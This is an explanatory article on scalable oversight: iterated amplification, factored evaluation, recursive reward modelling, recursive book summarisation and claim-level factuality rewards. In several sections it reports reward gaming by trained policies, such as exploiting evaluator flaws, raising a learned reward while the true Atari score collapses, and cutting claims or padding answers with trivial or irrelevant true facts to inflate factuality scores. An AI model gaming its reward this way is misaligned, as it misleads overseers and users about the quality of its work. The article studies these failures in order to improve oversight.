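# Using slow task decomposition only to oversee fast end-to-end AI models

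## What does it mean to decompose only the overseer's work?

Task decomposition means splitting a hard task into smaller pieces, solving or checking each piece separately, and combining the results. It makes reasoning easier to inspect, because a person can check one small step without following the whole. It also takes more time and computing power than asking a single model for the answer, and the answer is often worse. Since about 2018, some researchers in AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend) have worked on keeping the easier inspection without the slowness, by letting the model that users deal with answer directly and decomposing only the work of judging it.

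Suppose a company wants a model that writes research reports. A user asks whether a city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the model writes, in one pass, a report that makes 40 factual claims about battery life, depot costs and so on. Checking the report is slower. If one claim is that the buses lose a quarter of their range in freezing weather, somebody has to find the source, judge whether it is any good, and see whether it supports the claim as worded, then do the same for the other 39 claims.

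The fast model in this example is the *policy*, the model that the company trains and later deploys. It is an *end-to-end model* because the company trains it on the quality of the finished report, without dividing the work into separately checked steps. The *overseer* is whatever judges the policy or supplies its training signal. It may be a human, a model, or a human working with many model calls.

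The overseer checks the report using a *decomposition tree*, which splits a question into subquestions, and those into further ones, until each leaf is easy to answer. Here the root question is whether the report is accurate and supports its recommendation. It splits into 40 questions, one for each claim, and each of those splits into perhaps three more (does the source exist, is it reliable, does the claim go beyond it?). That makes 120 leaves, 40 intermediate judgements and one final judgement, or 161 model calls to judge a report that took one call to write. An overseer that works through such a tree is a *decomposed overseer*, and using decomposition to judge an answer instead of producing one is *factored evaluation*.

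*Amplification* makes a system more capable by letting it, or a human using it, assign subquestions to many copies of the system. A model that overlooks the error in claim 17 when it reads the whole report may well catch it if one copy checks only that claim. In *distillation*, developers train a fast model to reproduce a slow process, or to produce outputs that the process rates highly. Alternating the two gives iterated amplification, the training algorithm that many of these proposals derive from.

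### Three places to put the decomposition

A developer can use the tree in the product or in training, and also to audit the finished model. In the product, when a user asks about buses, many model calls each research a small question, and a last call assembles the report. In training, the policy writes its report in one pass, and the tree supplies either a grade, which becomes the reward, or a better report, which the policy learns to copy. In an audit, the developer runs the full check on a few hundred reports after training to decide whether the model is fit for release.

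A mistake by the tree has different effects in an audit and in training. If the tree wrongly passes claim 17 during an audit, the company has a false belief about its model, whereas the same mistake made throughout training teaches the model to write claims like that one.

A policy trained this way falls between two pure types of system described by Ought (2022), a non-profit laboratory that ran many of the early experiments on decomposition. Ought's example is an AI that advises on business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns, so it comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. The bus-report policy is end-to-end, because nobody supervises the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. But its reward comes from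 an evaluation made before the city buys any buses, so it also depends on foresight.

### Why developers keep the tree out of the product

The simplest reason to decompose only the overseer's work is that every user would otherwise have to wait for the 161 calls, and somebody would have to pay for them. Many of the calls can run in parallel, but those that combine results must wait for the leaf calls to finish.

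Lost context is a subtler problem. Ought (2020) found it in an experiment in which people judged claims about film reviews from short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and a judge who saw only those could easily agree. The rest of the review made it fairly clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties (one is a college graduate), but the evidence was spread across the text, and no short quotation contained enough of it.

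Decomposition can also reduce accuracy. In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured this loss in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which compares three ways of getting a language model to reason before it answers. In *chain of thought*, the model writes out its reasoning step by step in one go. In *factored decomposition*, the model lists subquestions, answers each in a separate context that does not contain the original question, and then uses the results to answer the original question. For example, to decide whether Scooby Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model works out what animal he is in one context, and the sizes of a Great Dane and of a pouch in others. *Chain-of-thought decomposition* is in between, with the subquestions and answers all in one context.

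The team wanted to know how accurate each method was and how *faithful* its written reasoning was, meaning how far the reasoning reflected what produced the answer. They tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, and planting misleading cues such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. If the answer barely changes when the reasoning is cut or corrupted, the model was probably not relying on it. If a planted cue lowers accuracy and the reasoning never mentions the cue, the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

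| Average over four question sets | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes (higher is better) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under misleading cues (nearer zero is better) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

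The same model scored 79.7% when it saw a few worked examples and answered without reasoning, so chain of thought added 6.3 points and factored decomposition added 2.1. On one of the four sets, elementary science questions, factored decomposition did worse than answering straight away (85.7% against 88.0%). Isolating the pieces probably explains both the gains and the losses, because a context that never contains the original question excludes its helpful cues as well as its misleading ones.

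These figures come from a model that shared its base with Claude 1.3, tested on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. No one seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The debate has also shifted, because leading models now routinely reason at length in a single context, and developers ask what they must give up to keep that reasoning readable. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers a developer who gives up a slight gain in capability because the change would make the chain of thought much less legible. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a forum post, describes pressure against legibility, since laboratories often cap the length of outputs during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and forcing a model to put all of its computation into text is inefficient. Legibility therefore still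 involves a tradeoff, though a different one from the one Anthropic measured.

### A performance cost becomes a training cost

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates two ways a safe AI method can be competitive. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger insists on both because a proposal can be perfectly safe but useless. Doing nothing, for example, carries no direct risk of catastrophe but doesn't change what other developers build.

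With the tree in the product, the penalty falls on performance. Every user waits for 161 calls and, if the 2023 result is any guide, gets a somewhat worse report. With the tree in the overseer, users get a one-pass report from an end-to-end model, and the developer pays for the tree during training. Grading 10,000 training reports in full would take 1.61 million calls, once. Running the tree for a million users' reports would take 161 million, and the bill would grow with every new user. (How large a training bill a developer can bear depends on how much more compute the overseer uses than the policy, and on what share of the outputs it evaluates.)

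When the decomposition tree moves into the overseer, its blind spots become errors in the reward. The user also receives an unchecked report from a model whose reports were checked during training, which gives weaker assurance than a checked report.

The conversion also works better for some kinds of training signal than for others. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In *imitative amplification*, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). In the limit of perfect training, M would match an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. Hubinger points out that if some hard problems need flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce, a model that imitates the tree will lack them too. M runs quickly, but the tree's ability to *produce* good answers still limits the quality of M's answers. Asking the tree only to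 *judge* answers loosens that limit.

### How Ought moved from imitation to judgement

Ought made this change in its own research. Ought (2018) described its work as "factored cognition", which meant breaking the thinking behind a difficult question into small, mostly context-free pieces that people could supervise without knowing the big picture. Participants in its experiments decomposed tasks to complete them, and Ought planned for machine learning to eventually take over their work. In March 2019 the lab switched to factored evaluation. It kept "factored cognition" as the name for the whole family of approaches and called the older one "factored generation".

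In a toy task of listing the nouns in a sentence, participants in factored generation would write the list, while participants in factored evaluation would say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for switching from factored generation to factored evaluation. If experts can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding their abilities out of small pieces. Ought especially wanted to use machine-learning systems trained end-to-end, as long as it could evaluate their output. Evaluating an answer is also often easier than producing one, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving it. Factored generation needed extremely large trees of subtasks for any task of interesting complexity, and the shortcuts Ought considered for shrinking them already came close to factored evaluation.

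The last reason is that training on demonstrations shows a model what to do but not which departures from it matter. A model that can't copy the tree's bus report word for word will deviate somewhere. Imitation alone doesn't teach it whether a clumsy sentence is worse than a wrong price, but the overseer's verdicts do.

Some alignment researchers worried about the switch at the time. Imitation learning gives a policy no particular incentive to exploit the overseer's flaws, whereas reinforcement learning towards a high verdict will, with enough training, find and reinforce whatever fools the evaluator. Defenders of the switch answered that the flaws need fixing anyway, because a competitive system must eventually search for high-scoring actions, and that search will find the same flaws. They added that a model trained to imitate ever stronger amplified versions of itself must at some point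 lack the capacity to do so exactly. The worry seems to me better founded as a description of what goes wrong in training, but the argument about capacity is hard to answer.

Ought reported that its early experiments had not yet shown the method to work reliably. In its main set-up, a judge had to decide which of two answers about a music review was honest. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, could read all of it, and the judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started a new round with a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a malicious answer. Ought reported that trees grew too large here as well. Work on one lasted more than two months and involved 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people, without reaching an answer at the root.

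The film-review experiment that followed used small, fixed trees. An expert wrote a claim about a review and backed it with subclaims and quotations, a second expert added rebutting quotations, and separate judges each rated a single step. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 of which had true root claims. People who saw the claim alone did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. Ought chose the settings that produced these figures after seeing the data, and under another plausible setting only 60% of the claims that passed were true.

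A rule that every step must pass will often reject long outputs even when they are correct. If a checker passes each true claim 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a bus report with 40 claims, all true, passes only about 45% of the time (0.98^40).

### Would end-to-end training have won anyway?

By 2022 Ought had moved away from judging end-to-end systems and was arguing that it is better to supervise process than outcomes. This puts the decomposition back into the system that does the work. Alignment researchers already disagreed about whether such systems could keep up with end-to-end ones.

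Sceptics of task decomposition pointed out that machine learning had long been moving towards end-to-end training and internal representations that people can't read. Hand-built structure might help a little at the frontier, they said, but a bigger end-to-end model would overtake it. Many decisions are easier to make than to justify, so a system that must justify every step is at a disadvantage. Around 2023 they could add that Auto-GPT, an early program that had a language model delegate subtasks to further calls, did not really work, and that a lab that wanted a capable agent would probably just use a lot of reinforcement learning.

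The other camp thought language models were improving precisely by copying human reasoning steps. It expected the gap between a snap answer and one reached with chain of thought, tools or decomposition to keep widening, and end-to-end optimisation to add little. One estimate gave a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context would bring gains comparable to those of chain of thought. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft decently using elaborate hand-written scaffolding around a language model, provided some evidence for this view, since its performance dropped when its builders removed parts of the scaffolding. Training an agent end-to-end is also expensive, so scaffolding might succeed first on many tasks.

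On training, sceptics of decomposition have been more accurate than its proponents. From late 2024, reinforcement learning on final results brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where proponents had forecast a marginal effect. Proponents were right about chain of thought and tools, which leading models now use heavily. But strict decomposition, in which each piece is done without access to the whole and checked separately, has not become the normal way to build a leading model. A developer who wants that kind of check on a frontier system therefore has to build it into the overseer.

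## How can a slow decomposed process train a fast model?

To train a model on a task, a developer needs a signal for which outputs are better. Sometimes a program can supply it, for example by counting the score in a game, and sometimes a person can, by doing the task or judging the model's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called iterated amplification for tasks where neither works, such as designing a city's transit system. Nobody can take in every detail of a transit plan, and waiting ten years to see how well the buses run is too slow. Iterated amplification builds a signal for the large task out of signals for smaller ones.

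According to OpenAI's summary *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the decomposed process requires that people who can't do or judge a whole task can still identify its smaller parts and do the smallest ones. For example, someone who can't secure a large computer network can still divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two. They can also judge whether a single line in a log file is suspicious.

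### The algorithm

The method has a human expert, H, and a model in training, X, which is the policy. The overseer is H working with copies of X, written Amplify(X), the same arrangement as Hubinger's Amp(M). X learns from Amplify(X) as it would ordinarily learn from H alone. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The developer draws a question Q, and H answers it with X's help. H asks a subquestion, X replies, and after a fixed number of subquestions H writes a final answer A. The developer stores the whole transcript.
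2. A second model, H′, trains on these transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestion H asks next and what H finally answers.
3. H′ takes H's place. It answers many more questions with X's help, and the developer stores only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning (learning to reproduce given answers), so that it goes from Q to A in one step.

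H′ is needed because people are too slow to produce the many examples that training requires. It only has to learn to split questions and combine replies, which is much less than X has to learn, so a modest number of human transcripts should be enough to train it.

At first X answers at random, so its replies don't help H. But H can answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle the easy questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. Amplify(X) stays slightly better than X throughout, because any improvement in X also improves Amplify(X). Training can be unstable because the answers X learns to copy keep changing. To stabilize it, Christiano and colleagues had H′ consult an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one. They also kept retraining H′, because H's decisions depend on X's replies, which change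 as X learns.

### One task by hand

The simplest of their test tasks is *permutation powering*. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 3 and 3 back to 1. The question is where an item ends up after k applications of the rule, written σ^k(x). H can look up a single application, and otherwise knows only how to halve the problem:

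σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

To find σ^13(1), H notes that 13 is 2 × 6 + 1 and asks X for σ^6(1). X outputs 8. H then asks for σ^6(8), and X outputs 7. H looks up σ(7), which is 5, and answers 5. X then trains on the question "what is σ^13(1)?" and the answer 5, but not on the steps in between.

X could answer the two subquestions because it had already learned sixth powers from third powers in the same way. Third powers need three lookups and no help from X. X's competence therefore spreads from exponents 2 and 3 to 4–7, then 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. H would need 63 lookups to work through the whole tree for σ^63. A training target for the same question takes two calls to X and one lookup, because X answers the subquestions directly. After training, the answer takes one call to X.

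Mistakes also spread upwards. If X gets sixth powers right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the target for σ^13 is right only about 90% of the time, because it needs two correct replies. Christiano and colleagues saw this in their training curves, where the amplified system was always slightly less accurate at one level than X was at the level below. Accuracy at the higher levels recovered as the lower levels approached 100%.

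### What the experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks of this kind. In each, X received a large object, such as a graph, and answered questions about it. A size parameter rose from 8 to 64 during training, going up a step whenever X predicted at least 85% of its targets correctly. They used a hard-coded program instead of a human to split each type of question.

| Task | Question | How one question splits | Queries to the decomposer |
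|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Two jumps of half the length, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find the definition of x, evaluate y and z, look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way from x to the labelled point, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
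| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | Find the next point on the path, ask how far y is from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to, over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks in at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on correct answers by ordinary supervised learning, though X never saw a correct answer to any question that needed splitting. The supervised model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while X needed the decomposer 6,000 to 24,000 times. Whoever played H would therefore have hundreds or thousands of times less work.

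Computation per question roughly doubled. Making one training pair took between three and ten calls each to X and H′, but X then trained on each pair about ten times, so making the pairs took about as much computation as learning from them. A separate machine generated the data in parallel, which kept the elapsed time the same. Christiano and colleagues also reduced computation by a factor of about ten by having X process each graph or permutation once and then answer many questions about it. The doubling therefore applies to tasks with shallow splits and reusable inputs, and a tree of 161 calls for one bus report would take much more computation.

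The researchers acknowledged that their experiments left much open. Because a program did the splitting, the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate the messy way they would do it. The tasks all had known answers, which made progress easy to measure, but the method is meant for tasks without them. X also learned only by copying answers, although the researchers suspected that many important applications would use rewards instead.

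The training questions were also easier to choose than they would be in practice. X has to be good at the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. A model that trains only on whether cities should buy electric buses gets no practice at estimating how much range a battery loses in the cold, yet Amplify(X) would have to rely on it for that estimate. In the toy tasks, a subquestion is a smaller question of the same kind, so ordinary sampling covers it. For a real task, the designer would have to construct the right mixture of questions and subquestions.

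### The tree disappears from the finished model

Christiano and colleagues call the hierarchy of subquestions something to be "discarded as an artifact of training". X has no recursive structure, and each training target uses only one level of splitting. They add that X may solve the task completely differently from H, using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. In the example above, a model that sees the entire permutation could notice that σ moves every element around a loop of eight, so thirteen steps are equivalent to five. H cannot use this shortcut because H never sees the whole permutation.

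They regard this as a strength, since solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than thinking about the whole. It also limits what the method offers in the way of inspection. Somebody can check every step that led to a training target, but those aren't the steps that X takes. (Whether X keeps the overseer's intentions along with its answers is a further problem.)

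The tree also doesn't have to be efficient, because it is discarded after it has been used for training. Suppose ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy alone. That would be too inefficient for a product, but it still provides useful training targets. X learns to do 10% better with one call, ten copies of the improved X do 10% better again, and eight such rounds would more than double performance if X learned to match the ten copies perfectly each time. The copies don't have to run in parallel either, so work that must be done in sequence only takes longer. In both respects, coordinating copies of a model is easier than managing a team of people, though Christiano and colleagues take the success of human organisations as their main evidence that coordination helps at all.

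Copying loses something, however, and X stops improving unless the gain from amplification exceeds that loss. Amplification also has to improve on the best that X can do by itself. Judging by the accuracy figures from Anthropic's 2023 experiment, factored decomposition could have supplied slightly better targets for a policy that answers immediately, but a policy that already reasoned step by step would have become less accurate by copying it. "It only has to help a little" is therefore easier to satisfy than a requirement of efficiency, but it is stricter than it sounds and gets harder to meet as the policy's unaided reasoning improves.

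### What AlphaZero has and amplification lacks

This algorithm most closely resembles *expert iteration*, the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network many times to look ahead, so it picks better moves than the network's first guess. The network then trains to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger. The network corresponds to X and the search to Amplify(X).

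In a board game, though, the rules determine who has won, so lost games eventually correct any errors in the search. Iterated amplification has no such external objective. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits the question and weighs the replies. To compare two transit designs, for example, H asks about usefulness, cost and risk, then decides how much unreliability to accept for a lower cost. X learns that judgement along with how to estimate costs. If H′ consistently gives reliability too little weight, X will do the same, and no final score will reveal the mistake.

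The lack of a score is also why developers use the method. With a reliable external measure, they could search for whatever worked best and wouldn't need a person to propose a decomposition. OpenAI described the difference as one between strengthening an existing signal and building one from scratch.

### Copying an answer or earning a grade

In the 2018 experiments, X copied answers that Amplify(X) wrote. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) develops a version called recursive reward modelling, in which the amplified system grades the policy's answers instead.

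Recursive reward modelling builds on ordinary reward modelling. In the ordinary version, a user gives feedback on the outputs of a model (the policy), a second model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and the policy trains by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model. This works as long as the user can tell good outputs from bad. For harder tasks, the user gets help from policies trained earlier. The first policy, A1, trains on the user's unaided feedback. A1 then helps the user judge the outputs of a more capable policy, A2, which then helps with A3, and so on. Leike and colleagues describe the scheme as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation.

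Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing a whole novel for every training step would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. The assistants are also trained by reward modelling.

A written example gives the policy more information than a grade does. If the tree writes a bus report for the policy to copy, the policy gets a target for every word, and the developer can reuse that report many times. A grade is a single number for the whole report, so the policy has to write many reports to learn what raises it. Because the policy changes as it learns, old grades soon apply to reports it would no longer write. No user, with or without assistants, could judge every attempt, so the scheme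 needs a reward model to grade them.

Grading requires that judging an output be easier than producing it, which Leike and colleagues, like Ought, think is true of many tasks. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question. Requiring an explanation solves this, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to come up with.

The assessment must also be exhaustive. If no assistant checks whether the bus report includes the cost of land for new depots, the policy can treat that cost in whatever way helps its grade elsewhere. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide up the assessment and another look for what the proposal omits. They leave open whether one policy's mistakes grow larger in training the next. They also reproduce a result from Atari games in which a policy was trained against a reward model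 that had stopped learning, and its predicted reward kept climbing while its real game score collapsed. Continued feedback during training lets the user correct loopholes as the policy finds them, so the slow overseer has to keep judging outputs throughout training, not just one batch at the start.

### Book summaries: a tree that stayed in the product

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) were the first to test either proposal on a difficult real task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. They describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. It also counts as recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help people judge the higher-level ones.

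A program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens (words or fragments of words). The model summarised every passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. For context, it also saw as many of the preceding summaries as would fit in its input. People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its own summaries. A reward model learned from these comparisons to score summaries, and reinforcement learning trained the summarising model to score higher. The people judged each summary only against the passage or summaries it was made from, so nobody had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that without this decomposition, each piece of feedback on a full-book summary would have cost more than 50 times as much.

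The experiment also compared imitation with reward directly, though only on the opening passages of books and with a small, 6-billion-parameter model. Training on 5,000 human-written summaries and 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as imitating 10,000 human-written summaries. When Wu and colleagues doubled the amount of data for both methods, the model trained with comparisons was clearly better. Comparisons were also three times faster to collect. People judged short texts in this experiment, so the result supports using human time for reward rather than imitation, but it doesn't show whether reward is still better when a decomposition tree does the judging.

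In the final test in OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for a human-written one, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model still scored well below the human writers. Ratings for whole books were lower than for any single step in the tree because errors at each level carried over into the next. Training at the higher levels was also difficult, and a model trained only on the first branch of each tree did about as well as one trained on all of it.

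Some mistakes came from dividing the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Resentment that builds slowly between two characters can also be lost if each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to use the lower summaries as an aid, so that a person judging a higher one could still consult the book. The top grade would then have measured how well the summary described the book rather than other summaries. They didn't do this because GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at once and because it would have complicated the work.

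The finished system still used the tree to summarise a new book, running through all 200 passages and every level above them, so the product relied on the slow process as well as the training. Wu and colleagues note that they could have distilled the procedure into one model that goes straight from book to summary, but that this would have needed a model able to take in a very long text. Current leading models can read a novel in one go, so that obstacle has largely gone.

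Their other reason for leaving out distillation still holds. Most of the computation goes into reading the passages, which a single model would also have to do. The leaves of an average tree contain about 120,000 tokens of book text, while the summaries higher up contain at most about 30,000. Distillation saves little when the leaves divide the input between them, but a lot when the tree rereads the same material, as when 120 separate checks examine one bus report. For book summaries, the reason to use an end-to-end model is therefore more quality than speed, since a model that reads the whole book can avoid mistakes such as confusing a dance with a marriage.

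### What developers have built since 2025

Deep Cogito uses the name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" for a method that amplifies a model through more search by the same model, without a person's way of dividing up the question. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters that the company says it trained this way, and *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the approach to 671 billion. The company spends extra computation to get better solutions from a model, then trains the model to produce them directly. VentureBeat reported that the company likened this process to AlphaGo's self-play. AI News reported that the v2 models' reasoning chains are 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a rival. Distillation should bring this benefit, though the figure describes the company's own product.

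Distillation has also become a practical way to speed up reinforcement learning. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a model for reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Because reinforcement learning on agent tasks takes a long time, the developers train by reward until progress levels off, replace the original starting examples with the trained model's own responses, train a better starting model on those, and then resume reinforcement learning. This loop doesn't need a decomposition tree because the rewards supply the objective.

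Trees do appear in *LADDER* (2025), where a model takes a hard integral and generates progressively easier variants of it. The model then trains by reinforcement learning on the whole collection, with a numerical calculation checking its answers. The variants are practice exercises, and their solutions don't combine into a solution to the original the way the two sixth powers combine into a thirteenth. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) argues that nothing guarantees that the variants a model generates are easier in any formal sense, and proposes using decompositions that a program can verify. Both projects can check answers automatically, which Christiano and colleagues assumed they themselves could not do.

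Most work on overseeing models without such a check has studied other methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists iterated amplification and reward modelling as proposals, but the earlier experiments it reviews are all on debate, in which two models argue before a judge. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) is probably the closest recent work to recursive reward modelling. It tests whether people and models find it easier to judge a critique of a critique than the original answer, and reports promising results, but it covers only the judging half of the method. No published project seems to have taken a person's way of splitting hard, open-ended questions, used it to produce training targets or rewards without any automatic check, and distilled the result into a leading end-to-end model. The 2018 experiments on toy tasks are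 still the clearest demonstration of the complete loop.

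## What happens when models are rewarded claim by claim?

The form of decomposed oversight closest to current practice only grades finished answers. The overseer splits the policy's answer into parts, checks each part and combines the verdicts into a single number, a *claim-level reward*. For the bus report, one model lists the 40 claims, a search engine fetches relevant pages for each, a second model labels each claim supported or unsupported, and a program calculates the share that are supported, which becomes the reward. The decomposition tree is only one level deep, and no person has to read the report.

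Some developers instead check a report against a *rubric*, a list of criteria drawn from the question, such as "the report includes the cost of rebuilding depots". This can reveal what the report leaves out, whereas checking the report's own claims can reveal what it gets wrong. In training, a policy can often raise its claim score by saying less and its rubric score by saying more.

### Counting supported claims

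The usual way to score claims comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It breaks a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and computes the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, this method assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that every fact matters equally, and that entries in the source do not overlap or conflict.

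FActScore's way of extracting facts suited biographies. In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the idea to other subjects with SAFE, which rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own, drops those irrelevant to the question and checks the rest through Google searches. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence.

Min and colleagues acknowledged that their score measures precision but not recall, so a model that writes fewer facts can score higher. Suppose evidence supports 36 of the bus report's 40 claims, for a score of 0.90. If the policy deletes everything except its ten safest claims, it scores 1.00 and the city learns much less. SAFE's developers repaired this with F1@K, which adds a target length K. With S supported claims out of T:

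precision P = S / T

recall at K, R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

| Bus report | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at K = 40 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cut to the ten safest claims | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Full, plus 20 trivial truths | 60 | 56 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

F1@40 removes the reward for cutting statements but rewards padding. Adding 20 statements such as "the city has a bus service" raises the score to 0.97, while correcting two of the four errors would raise it only to 0.95.

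The repair also depends on K. If K is 11 or less, the ten-claim report wins again. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produces. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the models in the group moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

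### Training on the score

Researchers first used these scores to sort stored answers. Tian and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question, ranked them by FActScore and trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labelled an answer desirable if its F1@100 beat the model's average, and also labelled individual sentences so that training could target the faulty ones. But grades for stored answers become less relevant as training changes the model, and grading new answers throughout training was too slow because VeriScore took about two minutes per answer.

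A team at Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 synthetic questions. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, the reward was:

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

J is 1 if a judge model prefers the whole answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. With λ at 0.01, one of the team's settings, these two terms add up to 0.914 for the full bus report and 0.933 for the ten-claim version. The full report scores higher overall only if J makes up the difference, which is possible with μ at 0.1.

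The main model used no separate detail term (λ = 0). Across six sets of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o, a stronger judge than the one used in training, picked the trained model's answers over the original's 54.4% of the time. The trained model made about 40 claims per answer, so grading each one took about 40 claim checks.

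The Meta team also trained policies without J. The policy trained on the first term alone reached 69.7% precision, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term raised precision to 74.5%, the highest in the comparison, and supported claims to 38.3 per answer, but the preference rate fell to 36.9%. The policy was adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. So the claim-level score had to be combined with an undecomposed judgement to remain useful as a reward.

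### Claim checks against a single judge

The most direct comparison is in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B on questions from real users with several rewards. One was a single judge's 0-to-10 rating of an answer's overall quality, and another was a VeriScore reward. In the paper's own method, a checker read the whole answer alongside retrieved documents and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

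| | Before training | Single quality judge | Claim-level reward | All-or-nothing evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers (%) | 61.9 | 65.4 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong short answers (%) | 60.6 | 58.4 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten capability tests | 61.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the claim-level reward beat the single quality judge by about 25 points. The evidence check, which doesn't split the answer, did slightly better still, even though the measure counts claims one by one. It also processed answers two to four times faster. Much of the advantage over an ordinary judge therefore seems to come from consulting evidence, and less from splitting the answer. Helpfulness dropped under the claim-level reward, similar to the drop the Meta team saw when it left out J.

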